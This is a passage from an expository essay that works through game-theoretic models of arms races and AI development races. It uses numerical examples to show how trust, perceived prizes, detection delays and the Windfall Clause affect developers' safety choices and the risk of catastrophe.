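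Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defined the term more precisely. Each side most prefers mutual arms reductions, least prefers to disarm while the other arms, and believes that the other most prefers to arm alone. Each therefore has the preferences of a stag hunt but thinks its rival does not. The two states that value AI at 2 and suspect each other of valuing it at 5 fit this definition exactly. For the same article, Plous also asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred.

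The evidence about American preferences is stronger because Plous surveyed senators themselves. But a senator who privately hoped for American superiority would have had good reason to tell a researcher that he preferred mutual disarmament. The evidence about Soviet preferences rests on stand-ins and official statements, and a government planning to cheat would have made the same statements. The Australian and Israeli legislators' answers show how the superpowers looked to informed outsiders, who could have been wrong about both. The surveys therefore make it plausible that the two sides misread each other in the 1980s, but they cannot show that Soviet leaders would have kept to an agreement. Plous accepted that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

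His proposed remedy was a clear series of disarmament initiatives with a time limit. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's analysis of a game in which one side moves first suggests why this might work. Suppose a state that values AI at 2 moves first, and its rival sees its choice and responds. If the state races, the rival will race too, and the state's payoff will be −2.8. If the state shows restraint, its payoff will be −1 if the rival wants restraint and −3.1 if it does not. Restraint is therefore the better first move if there is at least a 14% chance that the rival will respond in kind, compared with 30% when both move at once.

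If the rival has a 10% chance of mistaking restraint for racing, the threshold rises only to 16%. Going first becomes harder than moving together only when the chance of such a mistake is above about 52%. These results are encouraging, but they assume that a hostile rival never pretends to show restraint. If it did, a state that acts second could mistake the pretense for real restraint.

### How a small doubt becomes a certain arms race

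In the cases so far, a state races only if it is at least 70% sure its rival is hostile. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a much smaller doubt can be enough to start a race when rivals come in many types. In its model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get a payoff of zero. A government that builds pays a cost known only to itself, and gains a small advantage if its rival has not built. A government that doesn't build suffers a large loss if its rival does.

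Suppose the cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the advantage is 0.5 and the loss is 12. The 5% of governments with a cost below 0.5 will build regardless of what their rivals do. The other 95% would prefer that nobody built.

A government with a cost of 1 would not build if it were sure that its rival would not. But there is a 5% chance that its rival is hostile, so its expected payoff is −0.05 × 12 = −0.6 if it stays unarmed and 0.95 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.525 if it builds. It therefore builds, as does every government with a cost below about 1.08, which brings the share of governments that build to almost 11%. Governments with slightly higher costs now face an 11% risk that their rival builds, instead of 5%, so some of them build too. The share grows to 17%, then 25%, and reaches 100% a few rounds later. The only equilibrium is an arms race, although at least 90% of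 pairs of governments contain no hostile government.

Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this the multiplier condition. For every possible cost, the probability that a rival has a lower cost, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least as large as that cost. When the condition holds, the race is certain if there are any hostile governments, however rare. The condition fails if governments with low costs are scarce enough, because the fear then has nobody to spread to next. It also depends on the size of the loss. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) works out a simpler version, and by its formula a loss of 8 instead of 12 would stop the spread at 20% of governments.

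Baliga and Sjöström note that their model works the same way if governments differ in the private benefit they get from arming rather than in its cost, so it also applies to rivals who are unsure how much the other values AI. The same reasoning applies to the payoffs used above. Suppose each state's valuation of AI is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 3.05. Fewer than 5% of states would value AI above 3 and race regardless. But to hold back, a state at 2.95 must be 95% confident that its rival will too, and a state at 2.9 must be 89% confident. The required confidence keeps falling at lower valuations, but there are never enough restrained states left to justify it. Every state therefore races, even those at 2, which needed only 30% confidence.

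If valuations can instead be as low as 1.5, the spread stops once about 8% of states are racing, and the rest can hold back. A fairly small change in what each side thinks the other might be like can therefore turn a certain race into probable restraint. No government knows this range very precisely, so I would not read either figure as a forecast. The argument also assumes that the people involved follow the chain of suspicion through many steps, and a government that stopped after two would be less afraid.

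Baliga and Sjöström show that fear cannot spiral in this way if one government's preferences are common knowledge. In the arms example, a government that everyone knows to have a cost of 5 can safely hold back, because only 5% of its possible rivals would take advantage of it and the other 95% have no reason to fear it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's trusted player could not safely hold back because it thought its rival was probably hostile. Common knowledge of one side's preferences therefore prevents the spiral only when that side has little suspicion of its rival.

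### Can talk stop the spiral?

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which governments' cheap talk, meaning statements they can make falsely without penalty, is informative. This is surprising because every government in the model, peaceful or hostile, wants its rival to stay unarmed, so all of them would seem to have a reason to claim to be peaceful.

Before choosing whether to build weapons, each government announces either "Dove" or "Hawk". Peaceful governments say "Dove" and mean it. The toughest ones, including all those that would build regardless, also say "Dove" so that their rivals will stay unarmed. Governments in between say "Hawk" because they care most about matching the rival's choice, and saying "Hawk" leads both sides to make the same one. If both say "Hawk", neither builds, since each has shown that it is not a government that always builds. If only one says "Hawk",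 both build. If both say "Dove", peaceful governments don't build and accept a small risk that the rival lied.

This works because the governments in between choose not to say "Dove". Fear had spread through them from the hostile minority to everyone else. As hostile governments become rarer, the probability that neither side builds approaches one.

The chance of avoiding a race rises slowly, however, as hostile governments become rarer. For the example above, in which 5% of governments are hostile, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give about a 43% chance that neither side builds. With 0.5% hostile, the chance is about 71%. Both are much better than a certain arms race, but the model also has an equilibrium in which both sides ignore each other's messages. And if a rival is likely to be hostile, no message will persuade a government to trust it.

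Talk by third parties can make things worse. Baliga and Sjöström's 2011 article adds an extremist from one country who wants it to be aggressive and knows its leader's true intentions. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada. Both leaders know what the extremist is trying to do, and they would be better off if they both ignored him. But each expects the other to react to the provocation, so neither can safely ignore it alone. Even the extremist's silence is alarming, because it may mean his leader is already so aggressive that no provocation is necessary.

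### When the rival really is hostile

Some rivals do want to win at the other's expense, and a government that believes this about them is right. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would return cooperation instead of exploiting it, and he holds that mistrust can be perfectly rational. He calls a spiral of hostility "tragic" only if both states wanted only security. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, he argues that tragic spirals can happen but probably make up only a small share of actual conflicts, especially as information improves.

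Two sides that do not trust each other can fail to agree on joint restraint in a stag hunt, even though it would leave both better off, so trust matters even when a mutually beneficial agreement is possible. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes the Israeli politician Ehud Barak, who put less weight on trust and thought the real question was whether such an agreement existed.

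Kydd applies his theory to the origins of the Cold War and sides with the traditional account, in which the United States wanted security and was at first fairly trusting, while the Soviet Union was suspicious and possibly expansionist. This account of the 1940s need not contradict Plous, who collected his evidence in the 1980s and after. A government's belief about a rival can be right when it is formed and wrong forty years later, by which time it may be much harder to question.

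A government that trusts a hostile rival can suffer badly. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one. The British knew that Hitler's real strength was hard to judge, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler, who had no intention of keeping his promises, was what Baliga and Sjöström call an insincere dove. Cheap talk could not have exposed him, because a sincere dove would have said the same things.

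According to Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), a state's actions can reassure a rival by serving as costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd later used this idea to explain the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions, many of them unilateral, that an expansionist leader would not have made, and eventually even very suspicious Americans believed him.

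Scholars dispute how often hostility is real. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible. Acemoglu and Wolitzky challenge Kydd's claim on theoretical grounds. Kydd derived it from a game the two sides play once. If they play repeatedly and each cares only about the current round, tragic conflict can remain fairly likely even when the chance of misreading any single action is close to zero.

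The outcome depends on whether each side knows when the other has misread it. Suppose A shows restraint and B mistakes this for aggression. If A can see the mistake, it can try again, and two peaceful states will eventually learn to trust each other. Otherwise, B's next aggressive move looks to A like evidence of hostility, when B may only be responding to what it thought A had done. Both can then stop showing restraint, after which neither sees anything that would change its mind.

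Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar pattern in the dispute over Taiwan. Most Americans thought the visit by then-House Speaker Nancy Pelosi was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a serious escalation. Each government also maintains that its own policy has stayed the same and that the other side has changed.

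## How much safety do racers give up as the prize looks larger?

In the models so far, a company or government either races or restrains. Developers can also choose how much safety work to cut. A company might shorten six months of safety testing to five, or skip it entirely. Models that let racers choose how careful to be can show how much safety they give up as the prize looks larger. Several of these models also show that racers can give up most of their safety even when all their beliefs are correct.

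### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which reflects its skill and resources, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, which is the probability that its AI works as intended. If that level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

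A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A company with no ill will towards its competitors can still have a high enmity if it expects coming second to ruin it.

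Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable both are. The leader is ahead by Δ (delta) and has chosen a safety level of s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore better when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than that.

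With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to 0.05, but it would gain no more than by losing (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). If enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, and if enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety.

This is the best case for a given lead and enmity. If the leader expected the runner-up to drop all precautions, the leader would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, even at an enmity of 0.4. The runner-up would then have no reason to restore its precautions, since the loser's precautions have no effect.

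### How beliefs about the prize enter

The model fixes the prize at 1, so a team cannot overrate it directly. The team's beliefs about the prize instead affect its enmity, which is the gap in value between first and second place divided by the gap between first place and a disaster. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place 6 and a disaster 0, enmity is (10 − 6)/(10 − 0) = 0.4. The table shows what happens if the runner-up gets these values wrong and the leader, whose lead is 0.2, knows what the runner-up believes.

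| Runner-up's belief | First place | Second place | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Overrates first place | 30 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Underrates second place | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Overrates both by the same amount | 20 | 16 | 0.2 | 1 |

As in the models of racing and restraint, the harmful errors are those that widen the perceived gap in value between first and second place. Fear of disaster has the opposite effect. If the runner-up valued both places correctly but thought a disaster was worth −10 instead of zero, enmity would fall to 0.2 and the leader could be completely safe.

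The table is about the runner-up's beliefs because the leader's own enmity does not appear in the derivation. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but if enmities differ, a leader that greatly overrates winning will be just as careful as one that does not. The leader needs to know how the runner-up sees the prize. If the runner-up's enmity is 0.4 and the leader thinks it is 0.8, the leader cuts its safety to 0.25 when 0.5 would have been enough to win. This second-order misperception raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75% with no benefit to the leader.

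A leader that makes the opposite mistake loses the race. If it thinks the runner-up's enmity is 0.4 when the true value is 0.8, it sets its safety at 0.5, and a runner-up that sees the mistake can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70%, slightly lower than if the leader had judged its rival correctly. In the previous section, misplaced trust also hurt the trusting state but made accidents less likely.

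In a different model, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the racer who values winning most sets the level of safety for everyone. Each racer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point the technology destroys everyone. The danger depends only on the least careful racer, so keeping tighter restrictions than a rival lowers a racer's chance of winning without making anyone safer. The more careful racer therefore loosens its restrictions to match its rival's, even if it values winning much less.

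In Polborn's numerical example, the most eager racer values winning at a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. With two racers, the formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium. If one racer exaggerates the prize and comes to value winning at a fifth of that harm, both become less careful and the chance rises to 12%, even though the other racer values winning the same as before.

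The chance of catastrophe also depends on how responsive the contest is to differences in strength. If it is ten times as responsive, the chance is 42% even when both racers hold the original, lower valuation of winning. Polborn shows that if small advantages are decisive enough, everyone abandons restraint completely, even for a prize that is trivial compared with the danger.

People do accept such trades. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first thought Nazi rule was better than any risk of a bomb igniting the oceans or atmosphere. In the model's terms, he put no value on winning. He later accepted the test, provided the calculated risk was below about three in a million. Polborn calls the precision of that figure "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had picked the right model.

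### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ (mu). A low μ means that cutting corners matters more than skill. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The simplest case is the one where teams know nothing. If one of n teams cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing, where e is enmity. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so teams are less careful when enmity is high or rivals are numerous. The table applies the formulas for all three cases with μ = 1, so dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference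 in capability.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 0.4 | Two teams, enmity 0.8 | Five teams, enmity 0.4 | Five teams, enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| Teams know only their own | 52% | 63% | 68% | 80% |
| Teams know everyone's | 35% | 59% | 60% | 79% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every case. The reduction is largest when teams know nobody's capability (38 percentage points with two teams, 25 with five) and smallest when they know only their own (11 or 12 points).

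Teams are safest when they know no team's capability, not even their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. A team without this information cannot respond to either situation. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. In the table, the risk is highest when each team knows only its own capability, but this is not always true. If μ is 2 and enmity is 0.8, two teams face a 27% risk in that case and a 35% risk when each knows both capabilities.

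Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing about their relative capability, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now release models often and can test each other's, so they have a better idea of who is ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues' result is about knowledge of capability, and it does not imply that teams would take more risks if they knew how their rivals valued the prize. Abraham and colleagues also cite later work in which changing what racers know promotes cooperation.

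Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, but it can lower the risk in other cases. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In Polborn's model, the risk is highest with two racers, as long as no racer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. Going from two racers to five cuts the 6.7% risk to 4.5%, because slightly loosening restrictions is less likely to decide the contest when there are more rivals.

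### Promising to share the winnings

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes something more specific, that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate a meaningful share of their profits if those profits ever become extremely large, for example above 1% of the world's economic output. Since no company is likely to earn that much, signing costs little in expectation. O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with inequality and unemployment, but such a promise would also make losing a race less bad.

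Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The winner gives a share τ (tau) of its prize to good causes. Let d be how bad the companies consider such donations, on the same scale as enmity, so that 0 means as good as keeping the money and 1 means as bad as a disaster. Enmity is then multiplied by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

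For example, if d is 0.4, the clause has the following effects in the race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Five-sixths | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by signing the clause, which commits it to giving away most of its prize. Without the clause, it has only a one in four chance of enjoying the prize. Bova and colleagues find that companies generally gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous, and that signatories would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead, because even the leader usually prefers the clause to an unrestricted race.

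Exceptions include a leader so far ahead that it can already be completely safe, which would give up profits for no gain in safety. The clause also works only if everyone takes part, so in Bova and colleagues' version it binds nobody until every competitor has signed. And the companies have to believe the winner will pay. A company rich enough to trigger the clause might also be powerful enough to obstruct its enforcement, and a competitor that expected this would race as hard as before.

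The clause is also less suited to governments. A company that loses a race mostly loses money and influence, and donations to causes it values can make up for some of that. A share of a rival's profits would do little to reassure a state that fears the rival's weapons. The state would need a promise about how the winner would use its power, and that promise would be much harder to enforce.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

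Every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model has something to gain from AI, and none can choose how much to invest. Abraham and colleagues criticise the model for leaving out the incentives behind investment. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, address this with a model in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

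The expected payoff from reaching AGI also turns negative for companies once there are more than a critical number of them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains why in UChicago Harris (2026), published by the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so if others are racing, it may as well join them and hope to win. Dziuda and her co-authors think this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions in AI. They add that such a company might sincerely want regulation, since rules that bind everyone would reduce the pressure on it to sacrifice safety.

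Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of companies. When there are few companies, more resources can make AGI safer, because each company can spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few competitors. Nobody knows the value and dangers of AGI well enough to say whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

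When the number of companies exceeds the critical number, they are in much the same position as the two sides in the "suicide region" described by Tan, who rush to deploy AGI even though each expects to end up worse off. Tan needs only two racers for this result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader, so it has to weigh the danger it would add, and a greater fear of disaster makes it more cautious. Tan's racers add no danger by going first, so the size of the disaster does not affect their decision.

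Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. With the cost, odds and harm from the earlier example, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 22, but each side rushes to deploy AGI once it is worth more than 2.

In these models, developers can give up safety even when no one is mistaken. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 in Tan's example and one developer thinks it is worth 20. Correcting that error changes nothing, because the developer rushes at any value between 2 and 22. Learning the truth about its rival wouldn't help either, because the rival really is about to deploy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, correcting a runner-up that overrates first place can raise the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. The remaining 50% chance of disaster comes from competition between teams that understand the prize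 and each other correctly.

To reduce the danger further, the racers would have to change the payoffs. In Tan's example, the two sides would stop rushing only if the follower were guaranteed about 48% of AGI's value. Tan also proposes that a developer post a deposit before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice the harm from a catastrophe, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much if the catastrophe were global ruin. A smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes get its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to a slower and safer course. Faster safety research may not be enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that when companies can pause at any time, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances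 almost as fast as AI can.

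## What if a developer cannot tell whether its rival would ever stop?

A developer that is willing to stop may still keep going because it doubts that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this situation in *Racing to Ruin*. They begin with Davos in January 2026, where the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. They then ask what makes such a pause hard.

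In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit, π(x, y), rises with its own technology, x, and falls with its rival's, y. While either firm is still developing, there is a hazard, λ (lambda), which is the rate at which a disaster could strike and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and both keep earning from what they have built. If r is the rate at which a firm discounts the future, its payoff adds up, over all future times t:

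e^(−rt) × (chance of no disaster by t) × π(x, y)

### When each firm can see the other stop

Suppose one firm has stopped. The other should stop as soon as

(proportional growth in its profit from further development) ≤ λ

A firm that develops a little further raises all its future profits by some proportion, but it also risks losing all of them. If profits would grow at a rate of 0.5, the firm continues when the hazard is 0.4 and stops when the hazard is 0.6.

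This rule does not depend on the overall size of the profits. A firm that thinks AI is twice as profitable as it is, at every level of technology, also thinks it has twice as much to lose, so it stops at the same point. Errors matter when a firm misjudges how fast profits grow with better technology, or how much of that growth comes from being ahead.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the race has an upper limit. This is the point at which a firm would stop even if it thought its rival's technology would stay at its current level. That assumption is optimistic during a race, because a rival that is still advancing would take back some of the profits. At the limit, either firm can end the danger by stopping, since the other will see this and have no reason to go on alone. Ending the danger this way is worth more to each firm than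 continuing, so neither goes past the limit.

The lower limit is the point at which a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist.

The gap between the limits depends on how strongly a lead shifts market share, which is measured by γ (gamma). In one of their examples, better technology makes the market grow at a rate of 0.3, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The last column follows from their formula for the hazard.

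| Effect of a lead, γ | Monopolist stops at | Upper limit | Chance of disaster by the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.53 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% |

At these values, both firms can stop at the upper limit. If γ is really 0.5 but both believe it is 1, they stop at 3.47 instead of 2.53, and the chance of disaster rises from 58% to 78%. Overrating first place therefore does harm here too, even when neither firm misjudges the other's intentions.

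A higher hazard lowers both limits. Fear of disaster gives a firm a reason to stop here, unlike in Tan's race to deploy, because the firm can expect its rival to stop too.

### The waiting contest

A firm that halts a secret project may have trouble showing that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each firm learns of the other's stop only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the danger. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still developing or has already stopped.

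In the paper's main example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. The hazard is constant at 1, so a race would last one unit of time on average before disaster struck. Since the hazard is above 0.5, both firms would stop immediately if they could observe each other perfectly. At a discount rate of 0.1, a safe, steady income is worth 10 times the current profit, while racing forever is worth only 1.18 times.

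If detecting a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average, racing forever is an equilibrium. A firm would not benefit from stopping first if its rival will race until it notices the stop. The firms could still coordinate on stopping together, but the model does not ensure that they will.

With faster detection, an endless race is no longer an equilibrium, but each firm would still rather stop second and keep a small permanent lead. This is a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes the other will give in. If detection takes D on average, outlasting the rival is worth about 7.5 × D to a firm, while each unit of time spent waiting lowers its payoff by about 7.5, so it makes little sense to hold out for much longer than D. Moderate delays in detection therefore lead to moderate delays in stopping, provided each firm knows that the other is willing to stop.

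### When the rival might never stop

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival is willing to stop with probability p and otherwise will never stop. A rival that is willing to stop has the profits described above and responds to them rationally. The table gives a firm's payoff, as a multiple of its current profit, when the average detection delay is 2.

| What the firm does | Rival is willing to stop | Rival never stops |
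|---|---|---|
| Stops on a date when a willing rival also stops | 10 | 0.74 |
| Races past that date until it sees that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first and waits for the rival to notice | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Races forever against a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Stopping together is an equilibrium only if neither firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. This requires

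10p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 5.45p + 1.18(1 − p)

which holds when p is at least 8.7%. This is the trust threshold from the earlier games, with waiting for proof in the place of racing alone. Stopping first is a bigger gamble, since even a willing rival will keep racing until it notices. It beats racing forever when

3.24p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 1.18

or when p is at least 17.4%. These two cutoffs divide trust into three regions.

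| Trust in the rival, p | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Willing firms may stop immediately or race forever. Both are equilibria. |
| Above 17.4% | Willing firms may still race forever, but the probability is limited. |

In the lowest region, two firms that would both be willing to stop will race until a disaster occurs, because each is more than 91% sure that the other would never stop. In the middle region, they are safe if both expect to stop on the same date, but neither will stop first if it expects the other to keep racing.

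In the highest region, an endless race between two willing firms requires both to hold out forever. If a firm thinks a willing rival would very probably hold out, it learns little from a long silence about whether the rival is willing, so its trust stays above 17.4% and it does better by stopping. Unless one firm is certain to stop, each firm's probability of holding out forever is therefore at most the odds at the 17.4% cutoff divided by the odds at the actual level of trust, where the odds for trust p are p/(1 − p). The probability that both hold out is at most the square of that ratio, so the chance of an endless race between two willing firms is at most 24% when trust is 30%, and at most about 4% when trust is 50%.

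These limits apply only if both firms are willing to stop. If the 50% is also accurate, so that half of all firms would never stop, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two is such a firm, in which case disaster is certain. Greater trust removes only the danger that comes from suspecting a rival that would in fact stop.

The cutoffs are low because the example is so dangerous. Racing is worth little, so even a small chance of a safe stop is attractive. If the hazard were 0.8 instead of 1, the same formulas would give cutoffs of about 17% and 24%. The model also has only one kind of willing firm, so fear cannot spread from one kind to the next, as it did in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model. Real developers may therefore need more trust than the model implies.

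Fudenberg and Koh describe the rival that never stops as irrational, a "crazy type". It could also be interpreted as a rival with an extreme view of AI's benefits, although the paper does not offer this interpretation. In the example, a firm that believed its profits would grow at a rate above 1 would think the gains from development outweighed the hazard at every point, so it would keep going even after seeing its rival stop. The other firm could not distinguish it from a crazy type, and the payoffs in the table would be the same.

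The two readings suggest different remedies. Evidence might persuade a rival that has overestimated AI's benefits, but it would have no effect on one that never responds to anything. If both firms are willing to stop but each wrongly believes the other holds an extreme view, information about their real views could correct the misperception.

A firm's view of AI also affects how much trust it needs. Suppose both firms think profits grow at a rate of 0.7 with their own technology, when the true rate is 0.5. The cutoffs rise from 8.7% and 17.4% to about 19% and 32%. Two firms with 15% trust could have stopped together if they had valued AI correctly. With the inflated estimate, they are certain to race at that same level of trust.

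### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. It also means a firm loses less by letting the other stop first and waiting for proof, which undermines any plan to stop together. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example, with trust at 8.3%.

| Average detection delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome when trust is 8.3% |
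|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping together or racing forever |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Certain race |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Certain race |
| 0.4 | 21.3% | 7.2% | Partial coordination |

When detection is slow, a firm that waits for proof risks disaster for a long time, so if it expects a willing rival to stop today, it would rather stop today too. Cutting the average delay from 4 to 2 makes the firm prefer to wait, but stopping first is still too risky, so neither way of coordinating works. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to about 0.56.

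Even then, the improvement may be small. With a delay of 0.4, the formula allows up to a 75% chance that two willing firms race forever. Instant detection would lower that limit to about 30%, and no detection system could make stopping first worthwhile for a firm with less than about 4.7% trust. A government or industry body trying to make stops easier to verify would need to consider how much the developers already trust each other. Faster detection is useful if trust is high, but if trust is very low, a partial improvement could end the only arrangement under which the firms would have stopped.

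### More firms, temporary pauses and unknown dangers

With perfect observation, the upper limit holds for any number of firms, because each can see the others stop. It also holds if the hazard rises with the number of firms still developing, but the hazard from a single active firm then sets the limit, since the last firm must find it worthwhile to stop. Fudenberg and Koh analyse doubt about rivals only for two firms. Such doubt would probably do more harm in a larger industry, because the danger continues if even one firm never stops. If a developer has five rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to be willing to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all five are willing is only 33%.

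Fudenberg and Koh defend the stronger assumption that stopping is permanent by arguing that a firm might find it too costly to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. But many proposals are for a temporary pause or a slower pace, which their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, covers. In its model, firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises only if the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Each firm can see its rival's technology only after a fixed lag between internal development and public release, so a firm that speeds up in secret can build a lead before its rival responds.

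Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, each firm's profit rises at a rate of 2 with its own progress and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's, the discount rate is 3, and the hazard from getting ahead of safety is constant. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, however short the observation lag. If it is 0.6, they can do so only when the lag is below about 0.09, and if it is 0.9, only when the lag is below about 0.61. If it is 1 or more, they can sustain a safe pace however long the lag, although a race also remains possible. Faster observation never hurts in this model, but the model contains no rival that would refuse to slow down, so it leaves open whether faster detection could also backfire when firms can restart.

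Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the danger disappears when development stops. This is plausible if the main risk is losing control of a new system during development, but less so if criminals could misuse systems that already exist. In an extension, the hazard stays at the level it has reached, so stopping only prevents it from rising further. The upper limit then disappears in the earlier market-share example with γ at 1, because the growth in a tied firm's profits always outweighs the added danger.

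Finally, both firms in the model know the hazard and agree about it. Real developers disagree, and one that saw much less danger than its rival might never stop, even if the two agreed about AI's profits. Developers may also learn about the danger from each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay deploying AI to learn from its rivals' experiments, although a first-mover advantage can still cause firms to deploy too early. Uncertainty about the danger may therefore give a developer a reason to hold back that it would not have if everyone knew the risk.

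## Is the advantage of winning overestimated?

A belief about the prize is a misperception only if it differs from the prize's true value. Modellers can choose that value, but nobody knows what being first to superintelligence would be worth in reality, so anyone who calls a government's estimate exaggerated is making a disputed claim. The dispute matters because, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a moderate overestimate of the winner's advantage can make a race certain when a pause would otherwise have been possible.

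### The case for a decisive lead

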